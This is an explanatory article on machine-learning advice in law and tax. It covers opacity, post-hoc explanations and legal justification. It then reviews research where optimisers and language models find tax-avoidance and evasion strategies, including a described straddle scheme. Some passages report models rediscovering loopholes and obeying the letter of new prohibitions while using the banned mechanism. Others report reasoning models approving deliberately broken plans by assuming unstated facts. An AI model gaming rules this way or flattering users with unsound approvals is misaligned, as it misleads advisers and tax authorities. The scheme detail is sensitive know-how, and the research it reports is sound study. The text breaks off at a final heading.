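# Explaining machine-learning advice in law and tax

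## What is machine-learning advice in law and tax, and what is an explanation of it for?

Machine advice is any prediction, answer, recommendation or plan on a legal or tax matter that a machine-learning system produces for a person who will then decide or act. A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lawyers use these systems to forecast rulings, taxpayers to get questions answered, and tax authorities to choose returns for audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, though 77 of the 126 were still in development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.

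Law and tax also require people to give reasons. A judge must state the grounds of a ruling, and an adviser must be able to support a tax position. Often nobody can say why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer. How much that matters depends on the kind of system and on what the reader wants to do with an explanation.

### Three kinds of system

A predictor assigns a number to a case or a tax return. The IRS's Line Anomaly Recommender, for example, scores each line of a return for the risk of noncompliance and gives the whole return an overall score, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing, Enforcement, and Detection* (Byrnes, 2026) explains that the model estimates how the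 lines of a corporate return normally relate to one another, and that the further a line departs from the estimate, the higher its risk score. A company with modest sales and an enormous travel deduction would presumably score high on the travel line. The IRS trained the model on current returns, without labels from past audits to mark which returns were wrong. The model therefore detects unusual returns, and a person still has to find out whether they are incorrect.

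A search program looks for the best plan. For example, a retired couple with a pension, a savings account and some shares may want to know which to draw on each year to pay the least tax over their lifetimes. A programmer encodes the tax rules and the permitted steps. The program then tries many sequences of withdrawals, computes the tax on each and keeps the one with the lowest, often using a learned model to steer it towards promising sequences. It may return a plan that no adviser would have thought of. The only support it has for the plan is that the computed tax was lower than for the other sequences it tried.

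A language model answers in prose. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, then train it further for particular tasks (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Someone who asks whether she can deduct the spare room she works in will get a few paragraphs, usually with reasons and sometimes with citations. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning before or with the answer. The three kinds overlap in practice. *LLMs4All*, the survey by Ye and colleagues, includes predicting judgments, a task for predictors, among the legal uses of language models.

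### Complexity, secrecy and explanations after the fact

A black-box system is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), separated opacity that a company or state creates on purpose, by secrecy, from opacity that arises from the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. (She also counted technical illiteracy, where the obstacle is the reader's own lack of training.)

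A language model is opaque because it is complex. It has billions of numerical parameters, and an expert who can inspect every one of them still cannot read off the reasons for an answer. Secrecy can make even a formula short enough to fit on an index card opaque. Tax authorities have a motive for secrecy, since a taxpayer who knew exactly what triggers an audit could stay just short of the trigger. The published version of TIGTA's report redacts part of the passage on the model that selects individual returns for audit. GAO counted 65 of the 126 IRS uses as either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research. The remedy depends on the cause of the opacity, because a court can order an agency to disclose a secret formula, but no order can make a complex model understandable.

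When people cannot follow how a system works, developers often add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method or model accounts for an output after the fact. *How constitutional principles pave the way to eXplainable AI in tax law*, by the tax scholar Błażej Kuźniacki, contrasts this with building a model that people can interpret from the start. One post-hoc method is feature attribution, which scores each input for its share in a prediction. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the lender would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. To find such a change, an algorithm usually searches for an altered input that is as close as possible to the original. The resulting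 statement can be true of the model without showing whether the income figure on file was right.

A faithful explanation gives the real cause of the output, and sounding right is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose an audit model flags a café because of its postcode, but the explanation attached to the flag is low card takings. The officer finds this sensible and the owner collects bank statements to answer it, although card takings played no part in the flag.

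### A sound argument for an idea of unknown origin

A legal justification, unlike either kind of explanation, is the argument from statutes, rulings and facts that supports a conclusion, however someone first reached it. Tim Miller makes the same distinction for AI in general in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached.

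Lawyers knew the distinction long before they had computers. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, reported that in hard cases he went through all the material, brooded, and waited for a hunch. In one patent case, his hunch was that the device was a real invention. He then wrote the opinion to support it, and both sides accepted the result. Legal theorists call how a judge reaches a decision "discovery" and how the judge publicly defends it "justification". Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, traces the distinction's influence in legal theory to Richard Wasserstrom, who used it in 1961 to settle a quarrel between two schools by arguing that the American Realists had been studying discovery and the Formalists justification.

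A tax opinion, the formal document in which an adviser assesses a tax position, belongs to the justification half. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists its parts: an introductory statement, the facts and assumptions, the legal analysis and the conclusions. None of these is meant to record where the adviser got the idea, whether from a colleague, a competitor's brochure or a search program. The opinion does need authority. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that US regulations count statutes, regulations, court cases, revenue rulings and treaties, among other things, as authority. They exclude the opinions of tax professionals, although the authorities behind such an opinion may support a position. It would be strange to give a machine's opinion more weight than a professional's, or to treat a machine origin as a defect in a plan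 that the statute allows. Novelty does not rule a plan out either, because a well-reasoned reading of the statute can be enough by itself.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search systems, treats the duty to give reasons as an institutional question about which chain of official acts gives an answer its legal force. A legislature enacted the rule on a particular date and may have amended it later, and a court may have interpreted or suspended it. A reviewer (the person who must check machine advice before anyone uses it) can trace that chain without knowing anything about the system that suggested the answer.

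However, Hutcheson also wrote that lawyers attend only to the hunches that help their client win. Anyone who wants a conclusion badly enough can usually write an argument for it, and a language model can write one in seconds. So a written justification does little to show that a conclusion is right until someone competent has checked it against the authorities, including the unfavourable ones. Some theorists also reject a clean split between discovery and justification. Silveira draws on Bruce Anderson, who wanted a full statement of a judicial decision to include the other decisions the judge could have reached. Defenders of the strict split treat the judge's dead ends as irrelevant. A modest version of Anderson's idea applies to machine advice, because a reviewer who can see which plans a program rejected has more to test than one who sees only the plan it chose.

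### Why a risk score is different

A risk score about a person is a prediction from patterns, not a conclusion from a statute, so its only support is the data and the calculation. Byrnes considers a bare score, such as 94, useless to an auditor. He wants a ranked lead with reasons attached, for example that the reported gross margin differs materially from that of comparable filers, or that the declared payroll does not fit the scale of the business. An auditor can check these discrepancies whether or not they affected the score. But a taxpayer who wants to know why the IRS picked her, or whether the model treats people like her worse than others, needs the reasons that actually produced the score.

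Byrnes separates selection from the investigation and decision that follow. Selection affects the taxpayer even when the return doesn't change, because an audit takes time and money. The final assessment is a legal decision that needs its own support in law and evidence, but a good legal argument for it does not explain why the agency examined this person and not her neighbour.

A model's track record is another possible defence of its scores. Huang and Grote discuss it under the name "justification", meaning the case for using a model at all, not legal justification in the sense above. If a model predicts well on test data that resemble the real cases, that is a reason to use it, and on this approach its opacity doesn't matter. But this reason concerns the model's performance across everyone it scores, and the model may still be wrong about a particular taxpayer. This defence also requires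 evidence of performance, and TIGTA found that the IRS had not set up a process to evaluate whether its AI models performed better than the methods they replaced.

### What each reader needs

An adviser needs an explanation that lets her check the assumed facts, the cited authorities and any calculation. A faithful account of the model's inner workings would help her mainly by showing where to look for mistakes.

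To make a decision, her client needs to know the odds of winning, the money at stake and the consequences of losing. UNC Tax Summit lists several reasons clients request opinions, including written reassurance for the risk-averse, a defence against penalties and "a version of insurance".

The person affected by a decision may want to contest it. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better result next time. If a taxpayer learns that a deduction $2,000 smaller would have kept her out of an audit, she knows how to file next year, but she still doesn't know if the agency confused her bank account with someone else's. Huang and Grote therefore find counterfactual explanations like this one an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.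 They propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also finds counterfactuals and two other common methods of limited value for contesting a decision.

A court that reviews an official decision needs to know the grounds on which the official acted. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that in US administrative law, judges consider only the grounds that the agency invoked at the time. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later, but it may not add new ones. The justification for a tax opinion can be separated from how the opinion was reached, but this doesn't work for an agency decision, because a good argument that the agency finds afterwards comes too late. A post-hoc explanation from a separate model looks uncomfortably like the after-the-fact rationalisation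 that courts distrust.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations aimed at the people affected can serve the purposes of legal reasons. They argue that giving reasons in law promotes better decisions, due process, respect for human agency and the authority of the decision-maker. It improves decisions because people take more care when they must write reasons, but a model is not affected in this way. They find that machine explanations serve only authority well, which is worrying because it makes a wrong decision easier to accept. Their argument applies less to a professional adviser, who can check an explanation against the law before relying on it.

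### Avoidance, evasion and the ladder of confidence

Tax avoidance means lowering a tax bill openly and legally, for example by paying into a pension to get the deduction. Evasion means escaping tax illegally, typically by hiding income or making false statements, as when a shopkeeper leaves cash sales off the return. A tax strategy is a series of legal steps chosen to lower tax, and it may fail in court without being evasion. The taxpayer then owes the tax and interest, and perhaps a penalty, but has deceived nobody.

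An anomaly detector cannot distinguish between error, dispute, avoidance and intentional evasion, and Byrnes leaves that to human auditors. The statute sometimes groups avoidance with evasion. Under the U.S. Code (2021), an arrangement is a tax shelter if a significant purpose of it is "the avoidance or evasion of Federal income tax", so a plan that hides nothing can still fall under the stricter rules for shelters.

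For positions that might win or lose, US tax practice has a ladder of confidence. Its three main rungs, with the regulatory tests as The Tax Adviser reports them, are these:

| Rung | Test | Odds of winning that practitioners attach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Rests reasonably on at least one recognised authority; "merely arguable" is too weak | From 10–20% to one in three |
| Substantial authority | The supporting authorities are substantial in weight relative to the contrary ones | About 40% |
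| More likely than not | After analysing facts and authorities, the preparer reasonably concludes in good faith that the position would probably stand | Over 50% |

Only "more likely than not" has an official number. The odds given for the other levels are conventions, and for reasonable basis they vary between sources. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* gives roughly 20% or 25%, its *How Tax Opinions Help* gives one in three, and *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* gives 10% to 20%. Wood LLP assigns that lowest range to a position that is merely "not frivolous", although the regulations place reasonable basis significantly above that level. Substantial authority can exist on both sides of the same question. Advisers also write opinions at a higher level, "should", which Wood LLP puts at about 60%. Smith notes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that the "should" level has no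 direct basis in the tax code or regulations.

The standard a tax position must meet depends on the circumstances. According to The Tax Adviser, a paid preparer generally needs substantial authority for a position to avoid a penalty. A reasonable basis is enough if the return adequately discloses the position, but a tax shelter must meet the more-likely-than-not test with or without disclosure. The chance that the IRS will never audit the return does not count towards meeting any of these standards.

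A forecast is also not enough by itself, even though the standards for tax positions look like probabilities. A well-calibrated predictor might give a position a 70% chance in court, but the more-likely-than-not test still requires the preparer to analyse the facts and authorities and to rely on that analysis in reaching the conclusion.

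## How do optimising programs find tax strategies that nobody wrote down?

A program can find ways to avoid tax without being instructed to. It needs only a formula for what the taxpayer keeps after tax and the ability to try many courses of action.

### Reward and repeated trial

Suppose a freelancer has 100 of work to invoice over two years, and the tax is 40% on the first 50 of each year's income and 20% on anything above that. If she earns 50 in each year, she pays 20 each time, or 40 in all. If she earns all 100 in one year, she pays 20 on the first 50 and 10 on the rest, or 30 in all, so she keeps 70 instead of 60 for the same work.

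Reinforcement learning can find such a strategy. The programmer defines the states (here, the year and the work still to invoice), the actions (how much to invoice now) and the reward (income after tax). At first the program picks actions at random. After each attempt, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to a high total reward.

An action that brings little reward in the first year may lead to more in the second. Q-learning, a common method, accounts for this by estimating the total reward still to come for each action in each state. Invoicing 50 in the first year brings 30 now and 30 later, so the estimate settles at 60. Invoicing nothing brings 0 now but leaves 100 to invoice in the second year, which is worth 70. Invoicing all 100 in the first year is also worth 70. The program therefore learns to bunch income into one year, although its code contains nothing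 about tax avoidance.

With the two rates swapped, the same program would learn the opposite habit:

| Tax schedule | Total tax on 50, then 50 | Total tax on 100, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on the first 50, 20% above | 40 | 30 |
| 20% on the first 50, 40% above | 20 | 30 |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on discovery by automated search, warns that optimisation cannot distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. One of its examples is a six-legged agent that learned to move upside down without using its feet. A tax program likewise gives the same score to a pension contribution that the legislature meant to encourage and a chain of shell companies that it would have banned, if both save the same amount of tax.

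### Alternating incomes in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a simulation to design better tax schedules, and income bunching appeared as a side result. Four workers moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. The least skilled worker received 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled received 22.2. A worker's utility rose with coins, though by less for each extra coin, and fell with labour. Its reward at each step was the change in its utility.

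Each run lasted 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, a second learning program, the planner, set a rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the simulation collected the tax and shared it equally among the workers. The rates kept changing because the planner was also learning, and the workers received the current rates among their inputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the training method kept the planner's schedules varied, which exposed the workers to a wide range of rates and taught them to respond.

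The trained workers lowered their average tax rate by alternating between high and low incomes from one period to the next. They did this under both the planner's schedule and one derived from a standard formula in tax theory. Both schedules had income ranges where the rate fell as income rose, as in the freelancer's case. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the most skilled worker in a single run, comparing the tax it owed with the tax on a steady income of the same average. This shows that the behaviour can emerge, but it doesn't measure how much revenue a real government would lose.

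A program cannot find a strategy whose steps are missing from its list of actions. The workers could shift only the timing of their income, because the simulation had no companies, borders or ways to hide money. The survey similarly notes that the planner's results assume people respond only in ways the model includes.

### A firm that learns how much to hide

A program can also learn to evade tax if its available actions include hiding income. Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael (2018), in *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms*, simulated a firm under Greek tax rules, with a 24% tax rate and a 5% chance of audit. Each year the firm chose what fraction of its profit to conceal, in steps of 1%, and whether to pay for an amnesty if the government offered one. The firm's state included its audit status and how much it had concealed in each of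 the past five years, since an audit could reach back that far.

This gives about 64 trillion combinations of state and action, far too many for a table of estimates, so the researchers used a neural network to estimate the values. They first tried the method on a firm indifferent to risk, for which they already had an exact solution, and the firm's total revenue came within about 0.5% of that solution.

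Goumagias and colleagues then made the simulated firm cautious enough to match an estimate of real Greek evasion. With no amnesty on offer, it concealed about 27% of its profit in most years, but nearly all of it immediately after an audit that had covered the previous five years, when it had no old concealment left for an auditor to find. They concluded that the tax authority should spread its audits more evenly and include firms it had audited only a year before.

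An optimising program treats both evasion and avoidance as actions with a payoff. It counts the penalty only as a cost, weighted by the chance of an audit. A designer who wants only lawful plans has to remove the unlawful actions from the program's options.

### Searching through coded law

Finding plans that use companies and treaties requires a simulation that includes some law. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype and tests it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that saved multinationals billions of dollars in tax between roughly 2000 and 2020.

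In the prototype's version, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which sublicenses it to the companies that make the sales. Royalties move the profit in the other direction. The prototype lets a licensor charge 90% of the licensee's revenue. A German company with revenue of $300 million would pay $270 million to the Dutch company, which would pass on $243 million to the Irish one. If the royalties are deductible, $30 million of that revenue remains taxable in Germany and $27 million in the Netherlands.

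A state in this system is a list of facts: where each company operates, where its managers sit, which company is its parent, and who owns or rents the patent. The search starts with a single US company that owns the patent. The system can change the facts by creating a subsidiary, licensing the patent or transferring it. Company law determines when each action is possible and what follows from it. For instance, a company's location depends on where it operates under the European approach, but on where its managers run it under the British tradition.

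The researchers wrote these provisions as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and tagged each rule with a code for its legal source. Other rules define when a company may claim a deduction or exemption. If a company qualifies for several, the program takes the largest.

A plan's score is its utility, u = p − φ, where p is the group's profit after tax and φ is the cost of setting up the structure. A subsidiary that serves no purpose therefore lowers the score.

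The prototype finds plans with a randomised best-first search. The program keeps a list of the states it has reached, picks some by a weighted lottery, generates the states that can follow from them, and adds these to the list. The lottery weights states by two factors, closeness to the start and utility. In round t, closeness has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t), which falls from 100% at the start to about two-thirds by round 50. A program built only to find the best plan would probably shift weight to utility much sooner. Fratrič and colleagues also wanted average plans to compare with the good ones.

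They then selected the plans in which the group did business in all four main countries: the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. These plans are economically equivalent, so their after-tax profits should be roughly the same and form a nearly flat line when plotted from highest to lowest. The line instead dropped in sharp steps, and a step suggests that the plans on either side of it use different tax structures.

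The tags made it possible to count the rules behind each level. Plans on the top level applied each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less on the other three levels. The provisions concern Dutch relations with low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda, so the counts pointed to the Dutch part of the scheme. But the two provisions have identical counts on every level, so the counts alone can't show which one matters.

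The Irish part was less clear. Plans on the top level used the British rule about management more often than other plans did, but the researchers concede that this was not enough to identify the Double Irish. They added another program that learned rules to separate highly profitable plans from the rest. A graph of the strongest rules showed an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licensing to a Dutch company that licensed onward, which is the outline of the whole scheme. The researchers had set this program to describe schemes with one company in each of the four countries, so it did not have to work out which countries to include.

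### How little of the law the program had

The prototype's legal corpus has a dozen entries, including an EU directive on royalties, a few Dutch and US tax provisions, two old British cases on where a company resides, and a general "common law understanding" of licensing. Fratrič and colleagues chose, interpreted and coded this material themselves with a known scheme in mind, which made that scheme easier for the program to rediscover. The result shows that the method can work, but not yet that it finds schemes nobody has used.

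The utility formula also has no term for the chance that a court rejects the plan, so a high score doesn't show that the plan meets any level of legal confidence, not even reasonable basis.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025) point out that if all tax authorities were perfectly translated into code, finding strategies would only require running a simulation. They doubt that this scales, because translating even a few sections takes so much effort, so they have a language model propose a strategy without a search. Fratrič and colleagues had tried using language models to do the translation and found that even the larger ones were not good enough. They named coding legal rules as their main bottleneck.

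*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) removed part of that bottleneck by using language models to turn 26 US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of executable code. A model writes a small function for each box on a form. The system runs the functions on completed sample returns, compares every box with the correct value, and has the model rewrite any function that got its box wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-6, the finished code reproduced all 51 test returns, which accountants had written separately and which the system had not used to correct the code. When GPT-6 worked out returns directly, with web search but no code, it got 66% of them right.

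A search program needs a tax calculator of this kind to compute its reward. But forms are the easy part of the law, because their drafters wrote them for ordinary taxpayers. The forms compute tax on facts that someone has already classified. For example, no box on a US return determines whether a company incorporated in Ireland but managed from Bermuda counts as Irish.

A search is also more likely to run into errors in the code than a check of an ordinary return is. An optimiser may try thousands of strange combinations and keep whichever scores best. A coding error on a rarely used line, which 51 normal returns might never touch, could then produce the top-scoring strategy. Someone has to trace a surprising plan back to the statute before concluding that the loophole is in the law.

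### When the tax authority responds

Some optimising programs store a tax plan as a list of integers. *Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling and evolutionary search*, an MIT thesis, describes how a parser turns the list into a series of transactions so that the program can compute the tax. Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues rank the resulting schemes by how much they reduce the tax bill. The program then varies and recombines the best lists and repeats the process. Real tax rules also change once a scheme becomes known. In the same line of work, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) modelled this in *Detecting tax evasion* by letting schemes and audit policies evolve together.

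In the co-evolutionary version, audit policies also compete, and a policy does well if it catches the schemes then in circulation. Hemberg and colleagues say that when an authority shuts down one scheme, another, possibly more profitable, replaces it. They propose using their model to give tax authorities early warning of what the replacement might look like.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a language model instead of integer lists. They rebuilt 32 real rule systems as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. They gave the model the rules and a scoring scheme but did not ask it to look for loopholes. The model wrote plans, a second model simulated and scored the outcomes, and training reinforced the plans that scored well. Whenever an exploit succeeded, the system added a new prohibition to the rules.

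After 60 plans per rule system, the model had rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the historical fixes. In an environment on international corporate tax, the figure was 80%. Making the scoring penalties twenty times larger delayed the first exploit but barely changed how many the model eventually found. In longer runs, later plans often complied with the wording of a new prohibition but still used the mechanism it was meant to stop.

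It is less clear how much of this came from the reward. Sixty plans from the same model without any training covered 54% of the fixes, and since the loopholes are publicly documented, the model may have read about them. Liu and colleagues also tested 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, where such reading should help less. Training on each invented system found 52% of the planted loopholes, while plain sampling found 61%. But the best version of a model trained on the historical systems beat direct training in the invented worlds by more than 15 points, so the model does seem to learn something from the reward that carries over.

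Publishing rules in machine-readable form may make this kind of search easier. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that used Q-learning to choose how closely to approach a legal limit. When the rules became easier to compute, the share of firms just inside the limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The simulation's parameters were invented and don't represent any particular industry. The model also assumes that firms copy profitable strategies more readily when rules are computable, so part of the effect is built in. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that leads tax authorities to keep their audit triggers secret.

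### The plan is readable, the preference may not be

Each of these programs produces a plan that a person can read, whether a series of incomes, a fraction of profit to conceal or a chart of companies and licences. An adviser can check the plan against the law, but she may still want to know why the program ranked it above the alternatives. The reason might be a real feature of the law, a mistake in the code or an assumption that doesn't fit her client.

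A learned policy is a network of numbers that turns a state into an action, and it does not explain its choices. Zheng and colleagues explained the workers' alternating incomes by recalculating the tax on a steady income. They inferred this explanation from the workers' behaviour, not from the network. Goumagias and colleagues found their firm's policy too complex to represent compactly or even to visualise, so they sampled 25,000 of its decisions and fitted small decision trees, three questions deep, to predict how much the firm would conceal. The trees are post-hoc explanations, and the point about an audit leaving nothing to find is a human interpretation of the pattern.

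A search over coded rules is easier to trace than a learned policy. In the loophole prototype, each plan comes with the codes of the rules it used, so a reviewer who sees a suspiciously profitable structure can look up the Dutch provision it relied on. This record is faithful because the program applied those rules to compute the score. But it does not show which rule gave the plan its advantage, as can be seen from the identical counts for the two Dutch provisions. To find out, the reviewer could delete one provision, run the search again and see whether the top step of the curve disappears. With a learned policy, the same experiment requires retraining the network, which took Goumagias and colleagues about two days for each set of tax parameters.

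## Can language models invent a tax strategy and tell whether it works?

A language model can read the statute itself, whereas a search program can only combine rules that someone has turned into code. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would search the text of tax law for combinations of provisions that lower tax. Three years later, the same team tested language models. The models produced some good strategies, including one that seems to be new, but they were poor at telling good strategies from ones that don't work.

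### The idea behind Shelter Check

Many loopholes come from combining two provisions that are harmless separately. In 1974 the IRS ruled that a company that had paid for another company's shares with its own stock had a tax basis of zero in those shares (basis is roughly what the tax law treats the owner as having paid). A low basis usually hurts the taxpayer because it increases the taxable gain on a later sale. But another provision taxed US parent companies when their foreign subsidiaries acquired US property, and it measured the taxable amount by the property's basis.

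The accounting firm PwC combined the two. A foreign subsidiary with spare cash gave the cash and some of its own stock to a new US company in return for that company's shares. On PwC's reading, those shares had a basis of zero, so the taxable amount was also zero even though the cash had moved to the US. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

With Shelter Check, the IRS could have checked the draft ruling against existing law in 1974 and seen the problem. A judge's clerk could do the same with a draft opinion, and congressional staff could do it with a bill. If a scheme needs only two authorities and there are 100,000 in total, checking one new document takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking every pair of existing authorities takes almost five billion.

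The proposal left the final judgment to tax lawyers. Blair-Stanek and colleagues thought lawyers were good at recognising an implausible plan but bad at foreseeing how someone might misuse a rule, so they preferred software that flags too much to software that misses something. This approach only works if lawyers have time to review the flags.

### Thirty-six strategies, each with a broken version

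*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* bases its test on 36 known US tax strategies. Of these, 29 come from the IRS's public registry of "listed transactions", which taxpayers must report if they use them. The rest come from court decisions, an IRS news release and two well-publicised flaws in the 2017 tax act. The IRS keeps its public descriptions vague so that they can't be used as instructions, and writing out each strategy as a workable plan took at least nine hours of expert time. At $1,000 an hour, which is less than many tax lawyers charge, the full set would cost at least $324,000 to produce.

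Each file contains the legal authorities, the background facts, the goals, the steps, a legal analysis and one altered step that makes the plan fail. In the first strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that she bought for $100 and that is now worth $20. The $80 loss is no use to her because she pays no US tax, but an American could use it. She puts the asset into a trust, where it keeps its $100 basis, and the American buys into the trust for $20. The asset then moves to a second trust. The American alone can take what is in that trust, so tax law treats him as the owner. When the trust sells the asset for $20, the $80 loss goes on his return.

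The altered step gives that power to the foreigner instead. The loss then stays with her, and the American has gained nothing.

### What the models came up with

To test whether a model could invent a tax strategy, the researchers gave it the authorities, facts and goals of a known strategy and asked for a plan, without showing it any of the steps. The model still had a large head start, because someone had already picked the few provisions that work together out of millions of words of tax law and cut them down to the relevant passages.

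The team ran this test on two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's claude-3.5, and a tax expert graded the 72 plans from 0 to 3. A plan got a 3 if it worked under the authorities supplied, met the goals and was commercially realistic, even if it looked nothing like the original. A 2 meant that it needed a small repair or had overlooked some legal or economic issue, and a 0 meant that it could not be repaired. o1-preview got a 3 on 11 of its 36 plans and averaged 1.47, while claude-3.5 got a 3 on 7 of its 36 and averaged 1.23. Most of o1-preview's plans got either a 3 or a 0, so few were near misses.

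All 36 strategies have public sources, so the models could have seen them in training. If they had memorised the answers, they should have earned far more top grades. In a related test, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known strategy, and even the best result matched that step only slightly more than half the time. But the IRS keeps its descriptions vague, so there was little detail to memorise. The models may have known the general idea of a scheme and still had to work out the steps.

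### A straddle in a common trust fund

One of o1-preview's top-graded plans appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, a pool in which a bank invests money for several trusts. For tax purposes, the fund's gains and losses belong to the participants, in proportion to their shares in the accounting period when the fund sells. The plan also uses a straddle, a pair of investments chosen so that if one gains $100, the other loses $100.

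Suppose the fund is worth $1,000 and the taxpayer owns 80% of it. The fund enters a straddle and sells the losing half for a $100 loss. The other participants then pay in $3,000, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 20%. In a later accounting period of the same year, the fund sells the winning half.

| | Taxpayer | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $100 loss | $80 | $20 |
| Share of the $100 gain | $20 | $80 |
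| Net result for tax | $60 loss | $60 gain |

The taxpayer hasn't lost any money, because the winning half had already made up for the losing half when the new money came in, but he can still claim a $60 loss. The others must report a $60 gain, which costs them little if they pay little or no US tax. Congress wrote special rules for straddles, mainly to stop people from taking the loss in one year and the gain in a later one. The plan seems to avoid these rules because both halves are sold in the same year.

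The researchers looked for earlier versions of the scheme in court decisions, IRS documents and other material and found none. They accept that o1-preview's training data might have included private planning papers, but consider it unlikely because advisers guard those closely. That secrecy also limits the search, because if a law firm had quietly used the scheme in the 1990s, the researchers would probably have found no record of it.

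The closest known scheme to o1-preview's appears in the IRS's *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003). In that scheme, investors who don't care about US tax join the fund first and take the gain. The taxpayer buys an 80% share the following month, just before the fund sells the losing half of the straddle. In o1-preview's version, the taxpayer is in the fund from the start and takes the loss first, and the others dilute his share before the gain arrives. The prompt had supplied the authorities and goals of a known strategy that used a common trust fund and straddles, so the model rearranged familiar parts in a new way, as human tax planners often do.

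In a follow-up article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) call the plan fundamentally different from the 2003 scheme, but "probably a loser in court and likely a reportable transaction", meaning one the taxpayer must disclose to the IRS. That seems right, because changing the order of the sales doesn't resolve either of the IRS's objections to the older scheme. The IRS objected that the offsetting positions gave the fund no reasonable prospect of profit. It also warned that it might treat such a fund as a partnership and reassign the gains and losses to match the economics.

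The expert graded each plan against the authorities supplied, which were the ones the known strategy relied on. A court would also consider contrary authorities, so even a plan with the top grade may lose.

### Plans that cannot work

The researchers then tested whether models could judge a strategy. They used OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's claude-4 and Google's gemini-2.5, which are reasoning models (they work through a problem at length before answering), and Meta's older llama-3.3 for comparison. For each strategy they asked whether it was correct that the plan met its goals, and separately whether this was at least potentially viable. "Viable" stood in for reasonable basis. The models saw the original strategies and the broken versions, here without any legal analysis:

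| Model | Originals rated viable | Broken versions rated viable | Broken versions rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| claude-4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| gemini-2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| llama-3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

According to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, no expert would have called any of the broken versions viable. The researchers call the models' tendency to approve plans that don't work "agreement bias". While drafting the altered steps, they noticed that the models would make a plan succeed by assuming facts they hadn't been given.

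The zeros in the last column show very little, because the researchers kept rewriting the altered steps, ruling out one convenient assumption after another, until all three reasoning models stopped calling any broken plan correct. They didn't track the "viable" answers during the rewriting, so those numbers are more informative, though the rewriting probably lowered them too. The models might wrongly accept an ordinary bad plan, with the usual gaps in its facts, more often.

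The wording of the question may explain some of the bias. The models had to judge whether a plan was potentially viable "even if it is not necessarily correct". That sounds easier to satisfy than the reasonable basis standard, which a merely arguable position fails. Still, claude-4 approved eight more of the broken plans than o3 did, although both got the same question about the same plans.

Error rates like these would be a serious problem for a tax authority that wanted to screen strategies in bulk. Suppose it generated 1,000 plans, of which ten would hold up. If the rates in the table carried over, o3 would pass nearly all of the ten good plans along with about 330 bad ones, and claude-4 would pass about 550 bad ones. Someone would still have to review the hundreds of plans that passed to find the good ones.

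The researchers had designed the broken versions to fail, so they also asked the models to grade some of the plans that o1-preview and claude-3.5 had invented. They compared these grades with the expert's using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.48 for both o3 and gemini-2.5 and 0.30 for claude-4. Claude-4 never gave a grade of 0, and it graded half of the plans higher than the expert did. Some of the disagreement may come from the expert's grades, since grading a plan often involves debatable legal judgments.

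Models graded much better when they had an answer key. In an earlier check on the fill-in-the-blank task, where a model only had to compare a proposed step with the real one, its grades had a correlation of 0.89 with a human expert's.

### A readable argument still needs an expert

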